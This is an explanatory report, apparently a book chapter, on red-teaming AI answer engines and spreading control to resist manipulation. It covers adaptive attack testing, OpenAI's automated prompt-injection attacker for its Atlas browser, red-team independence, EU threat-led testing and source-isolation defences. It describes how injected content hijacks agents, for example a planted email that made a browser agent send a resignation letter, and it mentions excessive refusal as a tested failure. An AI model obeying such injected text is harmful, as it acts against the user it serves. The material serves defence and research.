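Suppose an operator picks 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and all of them fail. If each attack had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.01. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed. But a system that failed on 1% of a million daily queries would still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the operator would need to test about three million attacks and see every one fail.

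Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the collection, and attackers don't choose at random. Suppose one phrasing in 500 works. A random sample of 300 misses every working phrasing 55% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 phrasings has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it to succeed almost every time until somebody fixes the fault.

Adaptive attackers have beaten most defences that had passed fixed tests. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, reports that the company's latest models had nearly reached the top score on common robustness tests, yet an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained could break almost every model up to GPT-5.5.

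### Letting each result choose the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) directly compared fixed and adaptive testing. Its system uses three AI models. A Challenger writes a test, a Target responds to it, and a Judge decides whether the response was a failure. The system saves each result and uses it to choose what to test next from 12 kinds of risk, including prompt injection, invented facts and excessive refusal.

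The system makes many of these choices by Thompson sampling. For each risk, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where n is the number of tests so far and f is the number of failures. It then tests the risk with the highest number. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2), so a risk with four failures in ten tests averages 0.42, a risk with none in ten averages 0.08, and a risk with none in a single test averages 0.33. The system therefore returns often to a known weakness but keeps checking risks it has hardly examined. It must also vary the language, role or format of each new test, or it might repeat one successful test hundreds of times.

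The researchers started from 4,090 known test cases. In one condition they sent the stored prompts to the Target unchanged, and in the other the Challenger could adapt them. Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate in every model they compared. The difference was largest for agents that use tools, where replaying the stored prompts found almost no failures.

Another experiment kept one Target, Kimi K2.6, and tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges. Replayed prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge. Adaptive testing produced rates between 8% and 77%. The failure rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of Challenger explained 74% of the variation between pairings, and the choice of Judge only 6%. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the attacker was weak, so an operator that publishes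 one should identify the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the search is designed to return to places where it has found failures. Many of the failures had nothing to do with manipulation. In the tests of broad risks, most of the system's effort went to overconfident answers and errors that spread through later reasoning, and prompt injection rarely worked.

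On instruction-following tests, Kimi and GLM-5.2 showed less risk under adaptive testing than under replay, although the two sets of tests differed. A red team should keep its fixed tests to check whether old faults have returned, and use adaptive tests to look for new ones.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a repeating cycle of attack and repair. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by trial and error, rewarding it for successful attacks. It proposes a hostile text, and a simulator shows what the browser agent would do on reading it. The attacker can revise and retest the text several times before choosing a final version. The attacker can also see the agent's reasoning,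 which OpenAI hides from outsiders.

In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

When the automated attacker finds a new class of weakness, OpenAI trains the browser's model to resist it. It also changes the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and safety instructions, and the attacker then starts again on the improved system. OpenAI can feed attacks by real adversaries into the same cycle. The automated attacker found strategies that the company had not seen in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports.

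OpenAI does not expect this work to end. It considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, which fits the attack-cost model better than a promise of safety would.

Results from 2026 show large gains. OpenAI trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer merely by refusing more requests, and found no loss of ability.

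GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new, but the model's training had included GPT-Red's methods, and a different attacker may look for different weaknesses. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026, six months after the Atlas update and before GPT-5.6, the security company LayerX got past safeguards in Atlas and several other AI browsers.

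Attacks through outside content also remain harder to stop than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an answer engine because it constantly reads outside content. If that rate applied to each of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts were independent, 24 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

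*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection can consist mostly of versions of one attack.

The Atlas loop also leaves out false pages, which are the larger problem for an answer engine. Chen and colleagues found that they mislead models far more often than hidden instructions do. An operator could run the same loop with false pages, rewarding the attacker whenever the answer repeats the pages' false claim. Scoring would be harder, because software can check whether an agent sent an email but often can't check whether a claim is true. The team can avoid this difficulty by inventing products and events, since it then knows that every favourable claim about them is false.

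### What happens to the findings

Finding a weakness helps only if somebody repairs it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people who practise or take part in red-teaming and on observation of three public events. The tools have changed since the interviews in 2023, but the problems people described were mostly organizational, and better automated attackers don't remove those.

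Developers rarely told outside testers what they had done with the findings. One security practitioner called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" where developers had no process for acting on the results. Another interviewee pointed out that diagnosing a fault in a model does not show how to fix it. Software companies can often issue a patch, but fixing a weakness in a model may require retraining it or changing the system around it. An industry researcher added that the people who know how to reduce a harm often work far from those who decide how customers will use the model.

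Some organizations test for show. Singh and colleagues cite cases from older security practice in which organizations took certain machines offline before a test to avoid embarrassment. The operator of an answer engine could similarly test only well-covered subjects, where planted pages face the most competition.

Scope can also become too narrow without any bad intent. The organizers of a public event at the 2023 hacker conference DEF CON gave participants 21 categories of harm. One practitioner liked such lists because they prevent gaps, but said that people given a list tend to fall back on it, even when encouraged to look further. Payment can also narrow testing. Crowdworkers testing a model for Anthropic made templates and changed a word or two each time, which raised their earnings but taught the company little.

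A red team has to know the organization well enough to find its weak points, but it can also grow too close to the people it tests and become complacent. Confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from reporting problems. Some contracted testers chose not to tell the company about a safety problem because they wanted to write about it later without breaking their agreement.

### A mandate over all four entry points

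Training data, retrieved pages, user ratings and the system prompt usually belong to different departments. A red team that works for only one department will miss attacks that enter through the inputs other departments manage, so the team's mandate should name all four inputs.

| Entry point | What the team should try to find out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | whether planted text gets past the filters and changes a model | the data pipeline and a separate model to train |
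| Retrieved pages | whether false pages reach the model and change its answers | a private copy of the search index, and permission for harmless live tests |
| User ratings | how many coordinated accounts can change a verdict or a later model | test accounts and rating records |
| System prompt | whether one employee can change it without anyone noticing | change records and permission to act as an insider |

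Tests on a private copy are safe for the public but can't show how often a real attacker would get a page retrieved. A live test can measure this, but it should use an invented subject that nobody relies on, like Germain's hot dog contest, and the team should take the pages down afterwards.

The mandate should also cover every language and every version of the product, because the 2026 audits and tests found large differences between languages and between cheap and expensive models. A team that tests only the best model in English may be testing the safest part of the service.

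An internal team can check whether a single employee could change the system prompt, but investigating a change that the owner ordered requires someone whose job does not depend on the owner.

### Independence, money and the power to delay

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes rules for protecting a red team from the people it examines. Janssen designed them for reviews of company strategy, and nobody has tested them in practice, but most would suit an AI information service. An independent board committee commissions the work, and the manager whose project is under review cannot narrow its scope. Management may correct factual errors but may not delete or soften findings. The team can report any denial of access as a finding. Team members have no financial interest in whether the project goes ahead.

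The hardest case is a finding that embarrasses the company publicly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

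The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but the case shows why a company should write down in advance what its testers may share, with whom, and who resolves disputes. With such rules, an honest employee can avoid a violation, and an independent body can check whether an alleged violation occurred.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who reports to whom. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a Financial Times report that the company had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders all reported to its head of safety. Either arrangement could work, but to judge it, an outsider would need to know who can overrule those leaders.

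A red team's budget depends on how much of its work it can automate. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. A small service could not spend this much, but it could afford to imitate attackers who buy cheap placements. Setting the budget for several years would make it harder for a manager to punish an awkward report by cutting the next round of tests.

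Cost also affects how often to test. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team tested only major releases, because a full exercise for every small change would be expensive and slow. That schedule is too sparse for an answer engine, because the web and the attackers change between releases. The service could run automated attacks every day and reserve human campaigns for major changes and regular dates, perhaps four times a year. OpenAI says it will keep its automated red-teaming running while GPT-5.6 is in use.

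The team also needs some power over releases. Practitioners usually put red-teaming near the end of development, when a delay costs the most and managers have the strongest reason to dismiss a finding. An absolute veto might make the team reluctant to report uncertain findings, while purely advisory findings are easy to ignore. A sensible compromise is to block the release when the team can reproduce a severe finding, unless a named executive overrides the block in writing. The board would then receive the finding and the reason for the override.

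Each finding should have an owner and a deadline. A service can stop retrieving a planted page within hours, so a one-day deadline is reasonable for an attack that is already affecting the public. Retraining a model takes longer, so the service would need a temporary safeguard. When the owner reports a repair, the red team should retest it with new variants as well as the original attack, because the repair may block one wording without fixing the weakness.

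### Threat-led testing in European finance

European banks already work under a system of this kind. The European Central Bank and national central banks introduced TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common framework for controlled attacks on financial institutions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for institutions that authorities select. In these "threat-led penetration tests", testers imitate the adversaries most likely to attack the institution.

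A small control team inside the bank first proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority checks the scope. Threat intelligence specialists then study who might attack the bank and how, and write attack scenarios. The red team uses these scenarios to attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, without the bank's ordinary defenders knowing about the test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. Finally, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test according to the rules.

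DORA addresses several failures that practitioners described to Singh and colleagues. A bank can't quietly choose an easy scope, because the authority has to validate it. It can't prepare its defenders for the day of the test. It also has to send the authority a summary of the findings and its repair plan, so ignoring the findings is risky. The attestation is not a certificate of security, and TIBER-EU has no pass mark, so the bank has less reason to stage an easy test.

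The rules on testers balance knowledge against independence. Many institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must hire outsiders for every third test and get their threat intelligence from outside. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always hire outside testers.

Much of this would transfer to an AI information service. Threat-intelligence specialists could study the Chinese GEO network or the Pravda sites, and testers could imitate their methods with harmless claims. The staff who fight spam would not know about the test until it ended.

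DORA's testing model would need two changes to suit an answer engine. It requires a test at least every three years, although an authority can ask for more. The bicycle brand in the Chinese network changed its format within days, so a three-year test could only supplement continuous work. Success is also harder to define than in a bank. Everyone agrees that an outsider should not control the payment system, but people may disagree about whether an answer on a political dispute is slanted. Testing with invented subjects avoids that disagreement but provides only weak evidence of how the service handles real ones. For real subjects, the testers and the authority would have to agree on the standard before the test begins.

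### Outside researchers and publication

Outsiders, including Germain as well as Tang and colleagues, found many of the weaknesses known so far. Even a well-funded internal team is unlikely to try everything that thousands of strangers will.

Outside researchers who test models take a legal risk. Singh and colleagues report that US law does not protect good-faith testing, and that companies can suspend testers' accounts or sue them for breaking the terms of service. An operator can reduce this risk by promising not to take either step against researchers who avoid harming others, leave personal data alone and report what they find. It should also give them an address for reports and a deadline for its reply. OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, adds a safeguard and then tests again.

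The security industry publishes such findings through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the operator first and gives it time to fix the problem before telling the public. This works well when others don't yet know about the attack. If a campaign is already changing answers, a long silence mainly protects the attacker, so the operator should warn users early, even if it withholds the technical details.

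Publishing an internal team's findings is harder. One AI practitioner told the Data & Society researchers that more open reporting would have the biggest effect of any change, since companies now decide what to reveal. Singh and colleagues also warn that compulsory publication can lead companies to run fewer or easier tests. A workable rule would be to publish the number and severity of all findings at regular intervals, and the details of each finding after it is fixed. Confidentiality agreements with outside testers should end on the same date. Another interviewee suggested paying testers partly from public funds and charities, so they would not depend on the companies whose models they test.

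### Judging a red team from outside

An outsider can't watch a red team at work but can ask the operator for a few figures. The operator could start pursuing any of these figures for its own sake (Goodhart's law), so each needs a check.

| Measure | What it can show | How an operator could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to repair, median and slowest | whether findings lead to action | closing a finding before testing the repair |
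| Share of repaired weaknesses that fail again | whether repairs last | retesting only the original attack |
| Number of distinct weaknesses | how widely the team has searched | counting variants of one attack separately |
| Share of serious weaknesses that outsiders found first | what the team misses | discouraging outside reports |
| Releases that went ahead over the team's objection | whether the team has authority | grading serious findings as minor |
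| Tests at each entry point and in each language | whether the scope is too narrow | running many easy tests |

The time to repair should include findings that are still open. Suppose a team reported ten serious weaknesses, the operator repaired six of them in two days each, and four have been open for 90 days. The average is two days if it covers only the repaired weaknesses, but across all ten it is already 37 days and will keep rising until the other four are repaired.

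Two teams that work separately can also compare their lists to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 40 weaknesses, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

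Results from a small number of retests need the same caution as results from a small number of tests. If a team retests 30 repaired weaknesses and none fails again, the true rate of repeat failure could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation as for the 300 clean tests. An operator that reports "no repeated failures" should therefore also state how many retests were done and whether the red team or the people who made the repairs did them.

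## Does spreading control and sources make manipulation harder?

A red team may report that three planted pages can change an answer, or that one employee can rewrite the system prompt. Removing those pages or that employee's access leaves the service just as dependent on a few pages or people. The operator could instead try to ensure that no single page, company or person can determine what the public reads.

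An answer engine can draw on several sources for each answer, the public can consult several services, and an organization can divide control so that changing a system prompt takes more than one person. Each of these makes an attack harder only if the attacker has to get past several separate obstacles, and there are often fewer of those than there seem to be.

### When five services are safer than one

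Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five services, and a careful reader asks all five and believes the majority. If the five attempts are independent, the attacker needs at least three successes, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86%. The reader is nearly twelve times safer than with one service. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

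| How the services are related | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| independent | a majority | 0.86% |
| half of each service's risk comes from a shared index | a majority | 5.1% |
| all five read the same index | to poison the index | 10% |
| independent | any one service | 41% |

In the second row, the attacker has a 5% chance of poisoning the index, which compromises all five services at once. If the index isn't poisoned, the attacker has about a 5.3% chance of compromising each service separately. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the index, so adding more services that use it would hardly help.

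The same numbers apply to people. If any of five employees can change the system prompt alone, and an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. If three have to agree, this drops to 0.86%. Requiring all five to agree lowers it to 0.001%, but also lets any one of them block a correction, and the attacker has a 41% chance of corrupting at least one. Community Notes has a similar problem, since the safeguards that make bad notes hard to publish also make good ones fairly easy to hide.

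Majorities also fail when most of the services are likely to be wrong. If the attacker's chance of misleading each service were 60%, as it might be on a subject with no good sources, the majority would be wrong 68% of the time.

Few people ask five services the same question. Suppose the public divides evenly among five independent services, and an attacker has a 10% chance of manipulating each one. The attacker still misleads 10% of people on average, as with a single service. The chance of misleading everyone falls from 10% to 0.001%, but the chance of misleading at least some people rises from 10% to 41%, so large failures become rarer and smaller ones more frequent. This helps against an attacker who needs to reach most voters, but it helps less against someone selling liver tablets, who can profit from misleading a small share of the public.

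Splitting the audience among five services can also reduce the attacker's profit. In the earlier example, the attacker spent $1,100 and earned $6,000. If each service has a fifth of the audience, an attack on one earns $1,200, barely more than it costs. But this assumes that the attacker has to pay again for each service. If the same planted pages work on all five, the attacker pays once and still earns $6,000.

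The evidence is mixed. Martinez finds that commercial engines have few sources in common, which should make it hard for one page to reach all of them. However, the Chinese promotion network reached eight of the nine assistants that Tang and colleagues tested, mostly through copies on other websites. That count excludes pages that only named a client.

### Who does the defending

These calculations treat the strength of each service's defence as fixed. In practice, each operator decides how much to spend, partly by looking at what the others do. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, builds on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and uses city walls to compare three cases. In the total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best-shot case, there are several walls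 and only the highest matters.

Suppose that a total effort of x gives a chance of success of 1 − e^(−x), that each builder values success at 1, and that a unit of effort costs them c. A builder acting alone stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c, because more effort is no longer worth its cost. Take five builders with costs of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the total-effort case, the builder with the lowest cost does all the work, and the wall fails 5% of the time. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the builder with the highest cost, so the wall fails at least 50% of the time. Adding builders can only help in the total-effort case, since a new builder may have a lower cost, and can only hurt in the weakest-link case, since a new builder may have a higher one.

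Getting a spam network removed from the web is close to a total-effort problem, since every service benefits from anyone's work. Filling a data void is closer to a best-shot problem, because one reliable article can serve every answer engine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*) found in experiments that people left the work to others most in best-shot situations and least in weakest-link ones. Each operator may therefore wait for another to pay for the article, even though all of them want it.

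Varian also adds an attacker to the model, whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the attacks continue and the defender has to do everything possible. Breaking a large service into small ones can leave the public worse off by moving it from the first case to the second. A small service has less revenue to protect, and an attacker who reuses the same pages and accounts needs little extra effort to attack it too.

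### Fake identities

A majority also gives no protection if the attacker can add members. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, worked out how many identities one party can present when no central authority verifies them.

Suppose a system admits each participant who solves a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An attacker with the power of fifty computers can pass as fifty participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machines to create an unlimited number of fakes. If the system instead admits anyone vouched for by q existing members, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as they like. Preventing this requires everyone to have nearly equal resources and the whole system to check every identity at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic on a large scale.

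Fake identities reduce the share of hostile parties a system can tolerate. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of hostile identities and each hostile party can present g of them, the tolerable fraction of hostile parties is only about φ/g. For example, a system that can tolerate one-third of its identities being hostile can tolerate only about one-thirtieth of its parties being hostile if each attacker has ten identities.

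A trusted authority could prevent this by giving each party exactly one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way of enforcing that limit, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow.

### How many traitors a group can survive

A group can also fail when it knows who its members are. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some are traitors who may send different messages to different people. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals are sure to agree only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals in total, where f is the number of traitors.

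To see why three generals can't coordinate reliably when one is a traitor, suppose the commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but one lieutenant tells the other that the order was to retreat. The loyal lieutenant has now heard both "attack" and "retreat". He would hear the same if the commander were the traitor and had sent the lieutenants different orders, so he can't tell who is lying. A fourth general adds another report, so the loyal lieutenant can follow the majority. If the generals use unforgeable signatures, the problem can be solved with any number of traitors, because the lying lieutenant would need a retreat order signed by the commander.

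If the honest web pages all give the right answer, an answer engine needs 2f + 1 pages in total for a majority against f false ones, so three pages are enough to survive one false one. The theorem's 3f + 1 rule doesn't apply here because it is about a group whose members must all reach the same decision, and an answer engine is a single reader. The rule would apply if several operators wanted to keep a common list of manipulated websites with no one in charge. Without signatures, four operators could survive one dishonest member and seven could survive two.

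The theorem also assumes that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. A web page does not show who paid for it, so a service that counts three pages as three sources may be counting one party three times. Even honest sources can agree on a false claim if they all repeat the same mistake.

Douceur's result rules out reliable identities only in systems without an authority, whereas an answer engine has an operator who can decide which publishers to trust. Operators often leave that decision implicitly to someone else. Tang and colleagues note that an article on a big content platform gets retrieved because of the platform's reputation, although no editor has reviewed it. Douceur warned about this kind of implicit certification because the certifier may change its practices for unrelated reasons.

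### Services that make the same mistakes

Five services with different owners and sources can still fail together if their models judge evidence alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with groups of AI agents. They express the result as the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

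N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of the same small model had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes them worth 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand copies would also be worth 1.4. Ten agents trading in a simulated market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. Between models from different developers, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2.

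If the five services' failures had a correlation of 0.40, the chance of a compromised majority would rise from 0.86% to about 7.5% in a standard model of correlated failures (the beta-binomial). That is much closer to the risk with one service than to the risk with five independent ones.

Part of the correlation comes from the training stage that teaches a model to give the replies people prefer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of one model family, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 at this stage. The questions had only two possible answers and concerned popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they usually are. Most of the models were also far smaller than those behind today's services.

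*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of larger models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests that shared training data is one cause. These correlations probably overstate the models' similarity, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have no fault in common.

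Researchers call shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". The usual worry is that a single unexpected shock could hit everyone who relies on it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can also do harm without any shock or attacker. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both.

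In an invented example, two firms take turns hiring from three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. Each firm's own ranking is exactly right 50% of the time, a shared ranking is exactly right 53% of the time, and all are otherwise random. Each firm expects to do better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. But when both use it, their two hires are worth 12.65 on average, compared with 12.71 if both use their own. When the shared ranking is wrong, the second firm relies on the same faulty ranking as the first, whereas with its own it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

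The loss here is tiny, and it disappears once the shared ranking is right more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hiring also differs from answering questions, because two firms can't hire the same person but two services can both give the same correct answer. So Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is a weak argument against shared models in AI information services. The stronger argument is that an attacker who learns to fool one model can probably fool its copies.

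### Reading sources separately

An answer engine normally gives the model all the retrieved pages together, so a persuasive page can change how the model interprets the others. A defence called RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers. Schlichtkrull explains that this guarantees that an attacker who controls only some of the pages can't hide what the rest contain.

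Even with the guarantee, honest pages can still be outvoted. If three of ten pages are planted and the other seven are good, a vote gives the right answer. But if only four of the ten deal with the question and three of those are planted, the attacker wins. Reading ten pages separately also takes ten calls to the model and another step to combine the answers. The method suits questions that one page can answer, but works badly when a question needs the price from one page and the refund conditions from another.

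Begin and colleagues' experiments suggest when isolation is worthwhile. They compared agents who debated with agents who traded in a market and saw only the current price. With nine honest agents and one malicious one, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine malicious agents, debate fell to 44.0%, worse than guessing, while the market fell only to 59.6%. Debate was still more accurate when honest and malicious agents were equal in number. Isolation therefore looks most useful where attackers may outnumber honest sources, as in a data void, and may reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

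Other defences compare documents with one another. GRADA reorders retrieved pages by how they relate to each other, which can push down a page that fits badly with the rest. This should work well against a single false page but less well against a coordinated group, whose pages fit very well with one another. Li and colleagues add that RobustRAG, GRADA and a filter called TrustRAG all assume that a hostile page contains a falsehood, a hidden instruction or an answer chosen by the attacker. A promotional page with accurate facts contains none of these.

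Their own defence, which learns to rank such pages lower and gives the answering model advice about sources, shows what different kinds of caution cost. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with the use of honest pages measured against an answer given when there was no attack:

| Defence | Answers that used the attack page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| A general warning about manipulated sources | 36% | 72% |
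| The ranking model alone | 10% | 99% |
| The learned advice alone | 10% | 78% |
| Ranking model and advice together | 5% | 87% |

The general warning made the model discount nearly everything, so its answers lost honest evidence faster than they lost the attack page. Changing the ranking gave most of the protection with almost no downside. Adding the advice halved the remaining attacks but reduced honest evidence by 12 points, which may be acceptable for medical questions but not for questions about bicycles.

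Information from outside the retrieved pages may help more. In Schlichtkrull's invented scenarios, GPT-4.1 accepted 45% of the misleading documents when given only a fact-check and 25% when given only a warning about the source. The warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. This is encouraging for operators because they can apply one judgement about a source to thousands of claims, while each fact-check covers only one. However, the researchers supplied the warnings, and if a network keeps creating new accounts, those accounts will often have no record to warn about.

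### Counting coordinated pages as one source

Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence. Before the model writes its answer, a service would merge near-identical titles and copies on different websites. It would also consider both the publishing account's history and the platform's reputation.

In the bicycle brand's campaign, for example, one answer from Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" ranking and cited two pages on different websites. The pages share a passage of 2,630 characters, so together they gave the reader about as much evidence as one source, though they looked like two. If an engine finds three pages from a network and two independent, honest pages, the network has a three-to-two majority when the engine counts pages, but the honest pages have a two-to-one majority when it counts the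 network as one source.

Nobody has yet tested this advice on a working service. In the controlled test by Chen and colleagues, three apparently independent pages fooled Gemini 3 Flash about twice as often as one did. If merging reduced the effect of three pages to that of one, it would cut the attack's success rate by about half, but one planted page would still be quite effective.

Finding the groups is the difficult part. Tang and colleagues compared some of the network's placements and found that only 14% had a nearly identical title on another account, so merging by title would miss most of them. Checking timing and shared clients reveals more but also flags innocent publishers.

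### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia distributes control among its language editions. Each has its own volunteer editors, who choose administrators with the power to delete pages and block people. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and when other editors objected, the administrators reversed their edits or banned them.

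The Serbian edition, which is similar in size and age and written in a closely related language, faced similar threats but largely avoided capture. To find out why, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed members of both communities for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024). They propose that three conditions together made the capture possible: the Croatian edition seemed a valuable target, it was less open in its early years to giving new people authority, and its members preferred to run things through personal relationships instead of formal rules and procedures.

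This comparison covers very few cases and relies largely on what people remembered, so it can't show how much each of the three conditions mattered or whether another edition that met all three would be taken over. It does show that independence from a central operator didn't protect Croatian readers from the people who ran their own edition. The many honest editors of other editions didn't protect them either, because readers don't compare editions in different languages and believe the majority.

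The number of units also matters. Suppose 300 self-governing communities each have an independent 1% chance of being captured in a decade. On average, three will be captured, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will be. A single central body with the same 1% chance would probably avoid capture, but its capture would affect everyone. A federation can reduce both risks if its members govern themselves but outsiders can hear appeals and remove administrators. Attackers could try to capture those outsiders too, so their powers also need limits and fixed procedures.

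The three conditions also suggest what to check before handing decisions to a small group, such as the volunteers who rate notes in one language. An operator could ask how newcomers gain authority, whether written rules bind the people who already have it, and how many active members it would take to outvote them. In a community of 200 raters, the 5% to 19% that the attackers needed in Truong and colleagues' simulation would be 10 to 38 people.

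### What distribution costs

When five services each check the same claim, they duplicate work, and this can even reduce safety. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed this for organizations that assign several people to a task any one of them could do. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of false pages. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they catch 88%, fewer than the single reviewer. An operator can limit this by giving reviewers different jobs, with one checking the claim and the other checking who published it.

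Protection also becomes uneven, because large services can pay for separate readings and source histories, while small ones may have to buy a cheap model and somebody else's index. Varian finds that in weakest-link situations, making everyone pay for any failure does not generally produce the right amount of care, but setting a required minimum and holding liable only those who fall below it does. The minimum would have to be cheap enough for small services to meet, or it would drive them out and leave the public with fewer independent services.

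Small publishers may lose the most from defences against manipulation. A service that prefers sources with a long record will favour large news organizations over new websites. Martinez describes an early experiment in which adding citations to a page more than doubled the visibility of the fifth-ranked source and reduced that of the first by 30%. A defence that blocks this method therefore protects the sources that already rank highest.

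Requiring confirmation from several independent sources has a similar effect. A local newspaper that uncovers a scandal is the only source at first, and from the outside its report looks much like an invented claim in a data void. Under a strict rule, the answer engine would leave the story out until larger outlets repeated it. A better rule would let the engine report the story, name the newspaper, and tell the reader that nobody else has confirmed it yet.

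## Which parts of a service should be public, and can openness restrain its operator?

An answer engine that names the newspaper behind a claim makes part of its work public. The operator could publish much more, from its ranking formula to the model's instructions. Each disclosure helps people detect manipulation, including by the operator, but most also help people manipulate the service.

| Item | What a defender gets | What an attacker gets | What an ordinary user gets |
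|---|---|---|---|
| General policies | grounds for a complaint or an appeal | the line between permitted and forbidden acts | an idea of what the service tries to keep out |
| Ranking formula | a way to reproduce results and find faults | the cheapest change that lifts a page | little directly |
| Detection signals | a chance to spot false accusations | a list of habits to drop | almost nothing |
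| System prompt | a way to spot a slanted instruction | the wording of the model's defences | an explanation for some odd answers |
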